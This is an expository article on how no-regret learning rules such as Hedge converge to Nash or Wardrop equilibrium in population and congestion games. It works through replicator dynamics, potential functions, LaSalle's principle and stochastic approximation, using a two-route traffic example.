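# How no-regret learning converges to Nash equilibrium in population games: replicator dynamics, stochastic approximation and Lyapunov functions

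## Population games, equilibrium and regret

A population game models a very large number of small players who choose from the same short list of actions. The loss from each action depends only on what share of the population takes each action. The standard example is road traffic, where a driver's travel time on a route depends on how many others are on it, and one car has a negligible effect. The model also suits voters in a mass election, or many small buyers who face a few sellers.

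The usual notion of equilibrium in traffic goes back to J. G. Wardrop, who in 1952 described a state in which all the routes in use take equally long and any unused route would take longer, so no driver can save time by changing. Wardrop's description does not cover how drivers would reach this state. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten pointed out in 1956 that unless traffic tends towards it, such an equilibrium "would be just an extreme state of rare occurrence". If every driver learns from past delays and shifts a little each day towards the routes that have been quick, does traffic settle at such an equilibrium?

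Li, Wang and Nie (2023), in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational*, prove that one simple learning rule converges to equilibrium under mild conditions on the delays. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that other standard rules can make day-to-day traffic chaotic in the same kind of game if their step sizes stay large. Whether learning converges therefore depends on the game, the rule and the step size.

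### The game and its equilibria

*Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I* (Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) models the players as a continuum, the interval from 0 to 1, in which each player picks one of finitely many actions. The population state x lists the fraction x_a of players who take each action a, so its entries are non-negative and add up to 1. The loss ℓ_a(x) of action a is a continuous function of the state and lies between 0 and a largest value ρ. (The paper uses payoffs, which are losses with the sign reversed.) When drivers differ in where they start and where they are going, each group forms a population with its own actions, and the state lists the shares for all the groups.

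For example, suppose drivers choose between two routes for a trip. Let x now be the share of drivers on route 1, so 1 − x take route 2. Each driver on route 1 has a loss of x, and each driver on route 2, the narrower road, has a loss of 2(1 − x). The largest loss is ρ = 2, which occurs on route 2 when everyone takes it.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which every action in use has the smallest loss available. Transport researchers call it a Wardrop equilibrium. In the two-route example, both routes must be in use at equilibrium because an empty route would have zero loss, so their losses must be equal. Solving x = 2(1 − x) gives x = 2/3, and every driver then has a loss of 2/3.

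In a game with finitely many players, a Nash equilibrium is instead a state in which no player can gain by changing action alone. This differs from the population definition when there are few players. With ten drivers, one switch moves the shares by a tenth, so the driver has to account for the delay she adds. In a continuum she does not, because the share of an action is an integral over the players, and a change at a single point leaves the integral the same (Krichene, Drighès and Bayen, 2014, *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*). A player who switches therefore faces the same loss vector as before and only moves from one entry to another. So almost no player can gain by switching alone exactly when every action in use has the smallest loss.

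If the players draw their actions independently, the realised shares equal the expected shares with probability one, because the variance of an average over a continuum is zero. The population state therefore evolves deterministically even when every player randomises, so we can study learning through a single sequence of states x_1, x_2, and so on.

Proofs mostly use two other forms of the definition. One uses the average loss in the population, ℓ̄(x) = Σ_a x_a ℓ_a(x). A state is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every action has a loss of at least ℓ̄(x). At an equilibrium, all players have the same, smallest loss, which is therefore the average. Conversely, if no action has a loss below the average, then no action in use can have a loss above it, because the average would then exceed ℓ̄(x). All actions in use therefore have the same, smallest loss, so the state is an equilibrium. At x = 1/2,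 the two routes have losses 1/2 and 1, and the average is 3/4. Route 1 has a loss below the average, so an even split is not an equilibrium.

The remaining form is a variational inequality, a condition that compares one state with every other. A state x* is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

Σ_a ℓ_a(x*) (x_a − x*_a) ≥ 0 for every state x.

If the losses are frozen at their values at x*, the inequality means that no redistribution of the population lowers the total loss, which holds only if x* already puts everyone on actions with the lowest loss. By the same inequality, the equilibria are the fixed points of the map that sends a state x to the list of population shares nearest to x − ℓ(x). This map is continuous when the losses are, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Every population game with continuous losses therefore has an equilibrium, but this does not show that players will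 reach it.

### Congestion games and their potential

Congestion games have the additional structure that makes no-regret learning converge to Nash equilibrium. Players share a finite set of resources, such as road links, and each action is a bundle of resources, such as the links in a route. The load φ_r on resource r is the mass of players whose bundle contains r. Each of those players incurs a cost c_r(φ_r), where the function c_r is non-negative, never decreases, and has a bounded slope. The loss of a bundle is the sum of the costs of its resources.

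Krichene and colleagues compute the equilibrium of one such game, in which two populations of equal size travel on a network of nine links and their routes share some links. At equilibrium, a fraction 0.187 of the first population takes one of its three routes and 0.813 takes another, and both routes cost about 1.14. Nobody takes the third route, a direct link that costs 2 even when empty.

All the losses in such a game come from a single function of the state, the potential:

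V(x) = Σ_r ∫₀^{φ_r} c_r(u) du.

For each resource, V adds up the costs as the load grows from zero to its present level. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026) credits the result for a continuum of players to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten. Rosenthal introduced the counterpart for finitely many players in 1973, and V is often named after him. The derivative of V with respect to an action's share is the loss of that action multiplied by the population size. V is also convex, because integrals of non-decreasing functions are convex and the loads are linear in the shares.

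Because the losses are the slopes of V and V is convex, the minimisers of V are exactly the Nash equilibria. Moving a small mass ε of players from action a to action b changes V by ε(ℓ_b(x) − ℓ_a(x)) to first order, which is also the change in those players' combined loss. At a minimum of V no such move can lower V, so no action has a lower loss than an action in use, and the state is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, an equilibrium x* satisfies the variational inequality. Since the losses are the slopes of V, this means that V does not fall to first order in any feasible direction from x*, and by convexity x* is a global minimum.

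A population game may have many equilibria. In a routing game, for example, if two routes split and rejoin more than once, different mixtures of whole routes can put the same traffic on every link. But the equilibria form a convex set, and Krichene and colleagues show that each action has the same loss at every equilibrium. Settling at equilibrium therefore means that the state's distance from this set tends to zero.

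For the two routes the potential is

V(x) = x²/2 + (1 − x)²,

with slope x − 2(1 − x), the loss of route 1 minus the loss of route 2. It equals 1 when everyone takes route 2, 1/2 when everyone takes route 1, and 1/3 at the equilibrium x = 2/3.

Selfish learners who descend V do not necessarily minimise the total delay. They do in this game, because each route's delay is proportional to its traffic, which makes the total delay, x² + 2(1 − x)², equal to 2V. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, analyse a pair of routes where route A has an expected delay equal to its share x and route B always takes 1/2. The potential x²/2 + (1 − x)/2 is smallest at the equilibrium, x = 1/2, where the total delay is 1/2. A planner would send only a quarter of the drivers down route A, which would reduce the total delay to 7/16.

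### Regret

Players in a repeated game seldom know the cost functions, let alone V. A modest requirement for a learner is that, in the long run, she does no worse than if she had always played the same action. Her regret is her accumulated loss minus that of the best fixed action in hindsight.

Krichene and colleagues weight the rounds. Let π_t be the player's mixed strategy in round t, that is, her list of probabilities for the actions, and let γ_1, γ_2, … be positive weights. Her discounted regret after T rounds is, in expectation,

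R_T = Σ_{t≤T} γ_t Σ_a π_{t,a} ℓ_a(x_t) − min_a Σ_{t≤T} γ_t ℓ_a(x_t).

An algorithm is no-regret if, for every sequence of losses, R_T divided by the sum of the weights has limit superior at most zero. Setting all weights to 1 gives the ordinary definition. The guarantee is strong because it holds for any losses, but it is limited to comparisons with constant choices.

Suppose the whole population alternates daily between route 1 and route 2. A driver who moves with the crowd loses 1 on route 1 and 2 on route 2, an average of 3/2 a day. Had she always taken route 1, she would have lost 1 on the days it was crowded and 0 on the days it was empty, an average of 1/2. Her regret therefore grows by an average of 1 a day, which cannot continue under a no-regret algorithm.

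Regret compares a player's losses with those of a fixed action in hindsight. With few players, the recorded losses may not be the ones the fixed action would have met, because opponents would have reacted to a different course of play. In a continuum they are, because one player's choices never alter the state. Fudenberg and He measure the distance of a traffic flow from equilibrium by its average excess cost, the average loss minus the loss on the route with the smallest loss, which is zero only at an equilibrium. If the state never changed, the population's average regret would equal this gap. At a constant even split between the two routes, it is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 a day. A constant state without regret is therefore an equilibrium, so the only difficult case is a state that keeps moving.

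Field data on regret are scarce, and the best known come from Singapore. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, used sensors that logged students' positions every 13 seconds for up to four days. Among students who kept to the same means of transport, about 94% also kept to the same route. The researchers then compared each student with the fastest one who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time, by the same mode. Excluding those fastest students, the median gap was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean about 6 minutes, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. This "imitation-regret" is stricter than regret proper because the comparison route may change each day, but laxer because it ignores routes no schoolmate took. In a companion paper, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), the same researchers describe typical behaviour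 as consistent from day to day and nearly optimal. That consistency fits an equilibrium, but it could also be mere habit, and four days of data cannot show how the students arrived at their routes.

### Hedge and vanishing steps

The no-regret algorithm at the centre of the theory is Hedge, which Freund and Schapire brought into machine learning as a generalisation of an earlier method, weighted majority. After each round the player multiplies the probability of every action by an exponential of minus its loss, then rescales so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

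π_{t+1,a} ∝ π_{t,a} exp(−γ_t ℓ_a(x_t)/ρ).

The step size γ_t sets how strongly one round's losses change the strategy, and dividing by ρ scales the losses to lie between 0 and 1. An action with probability zero stays at zero, so every action must start with positive probability.

The same rule comes out of a trade-off. Let D(π‖π_t) = Σ_a π_a log(π_a/π_{t,a}) be the relative entropy, which is zero when π equals π_t and grows as the two move apart. Hedge picks the strategy π that minimises

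Σ_a π_a ℓ_a(x_t)/ρ + (1/γ_t) D(π‖π_t).

Without the entropy term, the player would switch entirely to whichever action did best last time. The penalty keeps her near her current strategy, and it is heavier when the step is smaller. To show that the two descriptions agree, we can set the derivative with respect to π_a equal to the same constant for every action, because the probabilities must sum to 1. This gives log(π_a/π_{t,a}) = −γ_t ℓ_a(x_t)/ρ plus a constant, which is the exponential rule.

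If all members of a population start from the same probabilities and use the same steps, the shares of the population follow Hedge too. For the two routes the update becomes very simple. Write logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)), which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity as x goes from 0 to 1. With x′ as the next day's share,

logit(x′) = logit(x) + γ(1 − 3x/2).

The bracket is half the difference between the losses of route 2 and route 1. It is positive below x = 2/3, where route 1 is faster, and negative above. At x = 0.1, the losses of routes 1 and 2 are 0.1 and 1.8, and one step with γ = 1 raises the share on route 1 to about 0.21.

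Applying the rule repeatedly shows that Hedge depends on the past only through the accumulated losses, each weighted by its step. With the steps as the discount weights, these are exactly the sums in the discounted regret. Li and colleagues, whose route-choice rule is Hedge in another notation, use this to explain an old puzzle about why twice as many drivers would choose one route over another when all routes in use have the same delay at equilibrium. If drivers judged routes by average past delay, the difference between the routes would shrink to zero and could not support an uneven split, but the difference in accumulated delay remains. Starting from an even split, the logit has to rise from 0 to log 2 ≈ 0.69 to reach x = 2/3, and it stays there because the excess delay that route 2 accumulated on the way to equilibrium still counts.

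The usual theory requires that the steps γ_t tend to zero and that their sum be infinite, and "vanishing" means both. Steps of 1/t or 1/√t qualify. Shrinking is not necessary, since Li and colleagues prove that the same rule also converges with a constant step below a threshold that depends on how sharply delays respond to traffic. If the sum is finite, play can stop short of equilibrium. In the two-route formula, the bracket 1 − 3x/2 never exceeds 1, so the logit can never rise by more than the sum of the steps. If that sum is 1 and play starts at x = 0.1, the share on route 1 can never pass 0.24. Large steps can overshoot instead. From the same start, a step of γ = 4 carries the share past the equilibrium to about 0.77.

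All this assumes, as Krichene and colleagues do, that players see the loss of every action, including those they did not take, as drivers might from a published list of travel times. Without that assumption, play may not reach equilibrium. Suppose commuters choosing between Fudenberg and He's routes A and B observe only the route they drive, and initially believe that A is delayed three times out of four on average. If they care little enough about future trips, none of them ever tries A, and they all drive on B even though A is empty and has no delay. If they are patient enough, they experiment, and the share on A approaches its equilibrium value of 1/2.

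### Three senses of convergence

The statement that play "converges to equilibrium" can mean three different things, and much confusion in the literature comes from sliding between them.

Average convergence concerns the weighted time average of the states, Σγ_t x_t / Σγ_t. It can hold even if the state is never near equilibrium. If the whole population repeatedly takes route 1 for two days and then route 2 for one, the average share on route 1 tends to 2/3, the equilibrium value, although each day all drivers are on one route. The drivers also have positive average regret, because they lose 4/3 a day on average, while a driver who always took route 1 would lose 2/3.

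Convergence on most rounds is a stronger property. It requires that, for any fixed distance from the equilibrium set, the rounds on which the state lies farther away make up a vanishing fraction of the total weight. With γ_t = 1/t, the first thousand rounds count for slightly more than the next 999,000, so "most" can depend heavily on early play. Even with equal weights, exceptions can continue forever. Suppose the share on route 1 is exactly 2/3 every day except days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when all drivers take route 2. There are then ten exceptional days in the first thousand and twenty in the first million. Each adds at most 2 to any driver's regret, so average regret still tends to zero.

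Convergence of play rules this out, because it means that the state x_t approaches the equilibrium set and stays close. The question about drivers concerns this kind of convergence. Where the equilibria form a convex set, as they do in congestion games, convergence of play implies convergence on most rounds, which implies average convergence. The cycle and the recurring jam are counterexamples to the converses.

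These distinctions also affect the speed of convergence. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) studies "optimistic" Hedge, a variant that counts the latest loss twice, in two-player zero-sum games. It measures distance from equilibrium by a gap that is zero only at equilibrium. In games with two actions per player and an equilibrium that mixes both, the smallest gap in T rounds shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/6), with one constant for all such games. The average gap over the rounds has no comparable bound, and in some of these games it is still of order 1/log T. A single run can contain a round very close to equilibrium and also a long unbroken stretch of rounds far from it.

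For congestion games, Krichene and colleagues obtain average convergence and convergence on most rounds from vanishing discounted regret alone. To show that play itself converges, they also need the learning rule to approximate the replicator dynamics. This is a differential equation in which an action's share grows at a rate equal to the average loss minus that action's loss.

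## The replicator equation and its Lyapunov function

The convergence proof for congestion games combines two older ideas from different fields. Transport economists had the potential V by the mid-1950s, and biologists had the replicator equation by 1978. V falls along every solution of that equation, which limits where a solution can end up. Researchers proved this for potential games in general in 2001 and for road traffic in 2004.

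### A potential without dynamics

Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten began studying road traffic at the Cowles Commission in 1951. Their *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (RAND report 1955, Yale University Press 1956) sets up a minimisation problem whose solutions are exactly the states that Wardrop had described. It uses the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which characterise the minimum of a function under constraints. For V, the conditions require a number μ such that every action in use has loss μ and every unused action has a loss of at least μ. This is Wardrop's description, and μ is the travel time that all drivers share at equilibrium. *Potential Games*, a handbook survey, dates the first potential function in game theory to this work.

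Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, found that none of the book's reviewers had recognised the result's importance, and that researchers took more than a decade to take it up. Beckmann and his co-authors gave no method for computing the minimum because they thought computers were too primitive. They called a static equilibrium "somewhat limited", but the dynamic model they had in mind described how the load on the roads varies over time, which left open how drivers might reach the minimum of V.

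### An equation from biology

Taylor and Jonker introduced the replicator equation in 1978 as a model of natural selection. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, derive it from a model with separate generations, and the continuous version is slightly shorter. Suppose that a population contains z_a animals of type a, and that their number grows at a rate g_a, which may depend on the mix of types. The share of type a is x_a = z_a/Σ_b z_b, and the quotient rule gives dx_a/dt = x_a(g_a − ḡ), where ḡ is the average growth rate. A type gains share only if it grows faster than the average. If each growth rate is a constant minus the type's loss divided by ρ, the constant cancels, and

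dx_a/dt = x_a (ℓ̄(x) − ℓ_a(x))/ρ.

Helbing showed that the same equation also arises when players, such as drivers, follow a simple form of copying instead of reproducing. In Krichene and colleagues' version, about once per unit of time, each player compares her loss with that of another player drawn at random. If the other player's loss is lower, she adopts his action with a probability equal to the difference divided by ρ. Otherwise she keeps her own. Dividing by ρ keeps the probability between 0 and 1.

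To see what this does to the shares, take two actions a and b, where a has the higher loss. Players on a make up a share x_a of the population, and each of them meets a player on b with probability x_b. The flow from a to b is therefore x_a x_b (ℓ_a − ℓ_b)/ρ, and nobody moves from b to a. If b has the higher loss, the flow runs the other way. In both cases action a gains x_a x_b (ℓ_b − ℓ_a)/ρ from its exchange with b, which is negative when a is worse. Adding up over all actions b gives

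dx_a/dt = x_a Σ_b x_b (ℓ_b(x) − ℓ_a(x))/ρ = x_a (ℓ̄(x) − ℓ_a(x))/ρ,

because the shares sum to 1 and Σ_b x_b ℓ_b is the average loss. If there are several populations, players compare themselves only with members of their own, and each population has its own average.

A player following this rule needs to know only her own loss and one other person's. Hedge uses the losses of all the actions, but it also leads to the replicator equation as its step size shrinks.

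An action with a share of zero keeps it, since the share's rate of change is proportional to the share itself. A positive share remains positive, though it may tend to zero. Losses lie between 0 and ρ, so the share's proportional growth rate, (ℓ̄ − ℓ_a)/ρ, is never below −1, and after a time t the share is at least e^(−t) times its starting value. Since the costs have bounded slopes, exactly one solution starts from each state, and it continues for all time.

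### Why the potential falls

For a single population of size 1, the partial derivatives of V are the losses, so the chain rule gives

dV/dt = Σ_a ℓ_a dx_a/dt = (1/ρ) Σ_a x_a ℓ_a (ℓ̄ − ℓ_a) = −(1/ρ) (Σ_a x_a ℓ_a² − ℓ̄²).

The last bracket is the variance of the losses across the population. With several populations, the partial derivatives of V also carry a factor for population size, and the result is

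dV/dt = −(1/ρ) Σ_k m_k Var_k(x),

where m_k is the size of population k and Var_k(x) is the variance of the losses among its members.

The variance comes from how players switch when they meet in pairs. A switch from a to b lowers V in proportion to ℓ_a − ℓ_b, and the probability of that switch is also proportional to ℓ_a − ℓ_b. The expected drop in V from a meeting is therefore proportional to the squared difference between the two players' losses, which averages to twice the variance over random pairs. The factor of two disappears because only the worse-off player in each pair can switch.

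A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all actions in use have the same loss. V therefore strictly decreases except at stationary points, which makes it a Lyapunov function for the equation. Since V is bounded below, it converges to a limit. This alone does not determine what happens to the state, because V might level off while the state is still moving.

By LaSalle's invariance principle, if a solution stays in a closed and bounded region, as population states do, and a continuous function V never rises along any solution, then the solution approaches the set of states from which V would stay constant forever. To see why, let y be a state to which the solution returns arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times. V tends to a limit v along the solution, so V(y) = v. Solutions that start close together stay close over any fixed stretch of time, so the original solution also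 returns arbitrarily closely to every state on the solution that starts at y. V therefore equals v all along this second solution, and the rate of change of V at y is zero.

In a congestion game, the rate of change of V is zero only at stationary points, so every solution of the replicator equation approaches the set of stationary points. Cycles are also impossible, because V would have to increase to return to its starting value. *On the Evolution of Selfish Routing* (Fischer and Vöcking, 2004) uses this kind of Lyapunov argument for traffic.

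With the two routes from before, where the losses are x and 2(1 − x) and ρ = 2, the average loss minus the loss of route 1 is (1 − x)(2 − 3x). The equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3x)/2, with dV/dt = −x(1 − x)(2 − 3x)²/2.

The equation has stationary points at x = 0, x = 2/3 and x = 1. The share on route 1 rises when x is between 0 and 2/3 and falls when x is between 2/3 and 1. At x = 0.1, the variance of the losses is about 0.26, and V falls at a rate of 0.13.

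### Stationary points that are not equilibria

All actions in use at a stationary point have the same loss, as they do at a Nash equilibrium, but an unused action may be better. When every driver is on route 2, route 1 is empty and takes no time. Yet nobody switches, because drivers learn only by imitating others, and all the others are on route 2. Similarly, when everyone is on route 1, the loss there is 1 and nobody tries the empty route 2. Of the three stationary points, only x = 2/3 is a Nash equilibrium.

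Fischer and Vöcking call a stationary point a "restricted" Nash equilibrium. All the actions in use have the same loss, so the state is an equilibrium of the game that remains when the unused actions are removed. Convergence to stationary points therefore means convergence to restricted equilibria. This is weaker than convergence to Nash equilibrium, since every corner of the state space is a restricted equilibrium.

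V also takes only finitely many values on the stationary points. Removing actions from a congestion game leaves another congestion game, whose potential is the same convex function V restricted to the states that use only the remaining actions. A stationary point is an equilibrium of the game that keeps only the actions in use at that point, so it minimises V over the states of that game. Its value of V therefore depends only on which actions are in use. With n actions in one population, there are 2^n − 1 non-empty sets of actions, so V takes at most 2^n − 1 values on the stationary points. The two-route game has exactly three: 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The network of Krichene and colleagues has two populations with three routes each, so there are at most 7 × 7 = 49.

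There may be infinitely many stationary points, for example when routes overlap, but V still takes only finitely many values on them. This matters when play proceeds in discrete steps, which can raise V slightly. If V took a whole interval of values on the stationary points, a path could drift upwards through them by small increases, but it cannot cross the gaps between finitely many values this way. The argument for finitely many values depends on convexity. Without it, equal losses on the actions in use do not guarantee a minimum, so two stationary points with the same actions in use can have different values of V.

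### Solutions that start with every action in use

Suppose that every action starts with a positive share, and that the solution converges to a state y where some unused action a has a loss below the average. Near y, the logarithm of x_a grows at a rate close to (ℓ̄(y) − ℓ_a(y))/ρ, which is positive, so x_a cannot tend to zero as convergence to y requires. Hence if a solution starts with every action in use and converges to a single state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.

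This argument does not cover a solution that approaches a set of states without converging to one of them. According to *Balancing Traffic in Networks* (2009), Fischer and Vöcking showed that solutions with all actions in use approach the set of equilibria, but their suggestion that each solution converges to a point holds only when the equilibrium is unique. *Selfish routing revisited* later found that almost every solution converges to a single equilibrium at an exponential rate, even when there are many equilibria. Krichene and colleagues rely only on the weaker statement about stationary points, because the regret bound completes their proof.

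Drivers can take a long time to switch to a better route that few of them use. The two-route equation has an explicit solution: the quantity x(1 − x)²/|2 − 3x|³ grows in proportion to e^t. From x = 0.1, the share on route 1 reaches 0.6 after about 6.6 units of time, during which each driver makes 6.6 comparisons on average. If only one driver in a million starts on route 1, reaching 0.6 takes about 18.4 units, and for the first 11.8 of these fewer than a tenth of drivers are on the faster route. The difference in loss is largest at the start, but the variance is tiny because hardly anyone is on route 1, so V barely changes.

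The derivative of the right-hand side at x = 2/3 shows that, near this equilibrium, the distance from it shrinks like e^(−t/3). Drighes and Bayen (2014), in *Stability of Nash Equilibria in the Congestion Game under Replicator Dynamics*, apply the same linearisation to congestion games with one population and find that the Nash equilibria are locally asymptotically stable, meaning that solutions that start close enough stay close and converge. For one population, Fischer and Vöcking also bound the time needed to reach an approximate equilibrium. Their bound is polynomial in the accuracy required and only logarithmic in the ratio of the largest possible delay to the optimal one, and an almost matching lower bound leaves little room for improvement. With several populations, their bound grows linearly in this ratio.

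All these results assume that drivers compare current delays. *Dynamic Selfish Routing* (Fischer, 2007) also treats the case where information about delays is updated only at intervals. Drivers who always take the route that last looked best may then oscillate between routes. Fischer proves that a large class of gentler rules still converges, provided drivers switch at a rate reduced in inverse proportion to the steepest slope of the delays and to the length of the interval.

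### Sandholm's positive correlation

The replicator equation is only one way a population might adjust. The economist William Sandholm looked for the property that makes V fall under many adjustment rules, which would give convergence for all of them at once. His *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* (2001) covers every game whose losses are the partial derivatives of one function. When the losses are differentiable, this means that adding players to action a affects the loss of action b exactly as much as adding players to b affects the loss of a. In a congestion game, both effects equal the sum of the slopes of the costs on the resources that a and b share. The symmetry can fail on real roads, where a lorry may delay cars more than a car delays lorries. The game may then have no potential, and a proof needs another Lyapunov function.

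Sandholm's main condition is positive correlation. Converted to losses, it is

Σ_a ℓ_a(x) dx_a/dt < 0 whenever the state is moving.

Since the rates of change sum to zero, the left-hand side is proportional to the covariance between the actions' rates of change and their losses. (Sandholm works with payoffs, so his covariance is positive.) An action may grow even when it is worse than average, as long as the population as a whole moves towards lower losses. In a potential game the left-hand side is also dV/dt, so V falls whenever the state moves, and every solution approaches the stationary points of the rule. For the replicator equation the left-hand side is minus the variance divided by ρ, so the condition holds.

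Positive correlation also makes every Nash equilibrium stationary. At an equilibrium, the actions in use already have the smallest loss, and only they can lose players. Any movement would therefore make the sum zero or positive, which would violate positive correlation. Sandholm adds a condition called noncomplacency, which requires that only Nash equilibria be stationary. Together, the two conditions guarantee that solutions from every starting state approach the set of Nash equilibria.

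The replicator equation is not noncomplacent, because of its stationary points at the corners, and Sandholm considers this "unreasonable in most economic contexts". A rule that meets both conditions goes back to Brown and von Neumann, who studied it for zero-sum games. Let k_a be the amount by which the loss of action a falls below the average, or zero if it does not. The rule is

dx_a/dt = k_a − x_a Σ_b k_b,

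and along it dV/dt = −Σ_a k_a². When all drivers are on route 2, k_1 = 2 and the share on route 1 starts to grow at rate 2, while under the replicator equation it stays at zero. But players who follow this rule must know the loss of actions that nobody uses.

Sandholm also shows when this descent benefits the population as a whole. If the delay on every road is a constant times the same power η of its load, the total delay is η + 1 times V, so any rule with positive correlation reduces both. R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection is a related special case, in which the replicator equation raises average fitness. With unequal powers, the total delay can rise while V falls. This happens on Fudenberg and He's routes A and B, of which only A slows down with traffic. Drivers who start at the planner's split move to the equilibrium, which lowers V from 13/32 to 3/8.

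Sandholm's theorem does not cover all no-regret learning because many no-regret rules violate positive correlation, as Krichene and colleagues point out. Positive correlation restricts the direction of movement at each moment, whereas regret depends on accumulated losses and does not determine the direction on any particular day.

For example, a common variant of Hedge multiplies the whole accumulated loss of each action by the current step size, which shrinks like 1/√t, and is also a no-regret rule. In the two-route game, starting from an even split, the logit of the share on route 1 equals the step size times the accumulated excess loss of route 2, divided by ρ. If the share is exactly 2/3 one day, both routes have the same loss, so the accumulated difference does not change. But the step size shrinks, so the logit falls and some drivers move to route 2 without any gain. At a share slightly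 below 2/3, route 1 is faster, but the shrinking step size can still lower the share on it, which raises V.

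## Stochastic approximation: from discrete steps to a differential equation

Solutions of the replicator equation move continuously, but players who adjust once a round move in jumps. A jump can overshoot, and chance in what the players observe adds an error to each round. One round of such a process has the form

x_{t+1} = x_t + γ_t (F(x_t) + U_t),

where F is the right-hand side of a differential equation dx/dt = F(x), and the error U_t is whatever part of the actual movement F leaves out. Without errors, this is Euler's method for solving the equation numerically. Stochastic approximation is the theory of these recursions when the steps γ_t shrink, and its main question is when the sequence x_t ends up where the solutions of the equation do.

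### Finding a root from noisy readings

The theory began with a problem about experiments. A response depends on a level x that the experimenter can set, and its average M(x) increases with x. She wants the level θ at which the average response equals a target α, but she does not know M and sees only single, noisy responses. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, correct the level after each response y_t:

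x_{t+1} = x_t + γ_t (α − y_t).

This has the general form, with F(x) = α − M(x) and U_t = M(x_t) − y_t, an error with mean zero given x_t. In one of their applications, an experimenter looks for the dose to which 90% of subjects respond. The experimenter raises the dose by 0.9γ_t after each subject who does not respond and lowers it by 0.1γ_t after each one who does. These changes balance on average when 90% of subjects respond.

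The proof follows the mean squared distance b_t between x_t and θ. Squaring the recursion and averaging gives

b_{t+1} = b_t − 2γ_t d_t + γ_t² e_t.

Here e_t is the mean square of α − y_t, which stays bounded because the responses do. The term d_t is the average of (x_t − θ)(M(x_t) − α), which is never negative because M increases. If the squares of the steps have a finite sum, the noise can add only a finite amount to b_t in total. Since b_t cannot fall below zero, the sum of γ_t d_t is also finite, and b_t converges. Its limit is zero if the steps themselves have an infinite sum, because a positive limit would make the sum of γ_t d_t infinite. Steps of 1/t satisfy both conditions.

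The equilibrium of the two-route example is a root of this kind, because the loss of route 1 minus the loss of route 2 increases with x and is zero there. A traffic authority that could set the share each day and time one car on each route would find the equilibrium in this way. But the proof applies only when there is a single root that the process approaches on average from every side, so it does not cover the replicator equation, which has several stationary points.

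### Ljung's differential equation

In 1970 Lennart Ljung, a doctoral student in Lund, was simulating classifiers that learned from their own output, and he could not tell why some runs converged and others diverged. He found the answer by studying a differential equation instead of the algorithm. He recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986) that he worked out many of the details on long walks in Gorky Park during an exchange visit to Moscow.

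Ljung (1976), in *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms*, first gives a heuristic argument. Late in the process the steps are small, so the state hardly changes over the next k rounds and F stays close to F(x_t). Adding up these rounds gives

x_{t+k} ≈ x_t + F(x_t) Σγ_i + Σγ_i U_i,

where both sums run over the k rounds. If the errors average zero, they largely cancel and the last sum is small beside the one before it. The process has then moved approximately as far as the differential equation would move in a time Σγ_i.

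Ljung then proves three theorems that make this precise. If the process keeps returning to a closed and bounded region from which all solutions approach some invariant set, then the process approaches that set too, with probability one. If F is minus the gradient of a function V with isolated stationary points, the process tends either to a local minimum of V or to infinity. He also shows that if the noise moves the process in every direction, the process cannot converge to a stationary point from which nearby solutions move away exponentially fast. This last result does not apply at the corners of a population game under rules like imitation, because the noise in an action's share vanishes as the share does.

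Harold Kushner and Dean Clark reproved these theorems with more advanced probability theory in a 1978 book. Still, Ljung's method requires knowing a set that attracts the equation's solutions, and the gradient result covers only isolated stationary points, while those of congestion games with overlapping routes need not be isolated. Benaïm (1996), in *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations*, removed all special assumptions about how the equation behaves. Benaïm and Hirsch (1996), in *Asymptotic Pseudotrajectories and Chain Recurrent Flows, with Applications*, generalized the result, and Benaïm (1999) collected the theory in lecture notes, *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*. Krichene and colleagues take their tools from these notes.

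### A clock that adds up the steps

The proof begins by changing the measure of time. Round t does not take place at time t but at

τ_t = γ_1 + γ_2 + … + γ_{t−1},

so that each round lasts as long as its own step. With steps of 1/t, the clock reads about 7.5 after a thousand rounds and 14.4 after a million. One unit of clock time that starts at round 1,000 ends near round 2,718, and a unit that starts at round one million takes 1.7 million rounds. Every later unit contains more rounds, each with a smaller step.

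The clock also converts times for the differential equation into numbers of rounds. In the two-route game, the replicator equation takes about 6.6 units of time to raise the share on route 1 from 0.1 to 0.6. That is about 410 rounds with steps of 1/t and 16 with steps of 1/√t. If only one driver in a million starts on route 1, reaching 0.6 takes 18.4 units, or about 55 million rounds with steps of 1/t and about a hundred with steps of 1/√t. If the steps had a finite sum, the clock would never pass that sum.

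To compare the process with a solution, we need a path that runs through all the times in between. The interpolated path w joins the states by straight lines:

w(τ_t + s) = x_t + (s/γ_t)(x_{t+1} − x_t), for s between 0 and γ_t.

During round t this path moves with constant velocity F(x_t) + U_t. A true solution that passes through w(s) would have velocity F(w(s)) there. The velocities differ because the path uses the value of F from the start of the round and includes the error U_t.

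The first difference vanishes as the steps shrink, since the state moves little within a round. For the errors, the theory requires that their accumulated effect vanish over any fixed stretch of the clock. For every length h,

the largest value of |γ_n U_n + … + γ_k U_k|, over all k with γ_n + … + γ_k ≤ h, tends to zero as n grows.

The errors need not become small. If U_t is +1 in even rounds and −1 in odd rounds, neighbouring terms nearly cancel, and with decreasing steps the sum never exceeds γ_n. But a constant error of 0.01 adds up to about 0.01h over every stretch of length h, however small the steps are, so the process follows dx/dt = F(x) + 0.01 instead.

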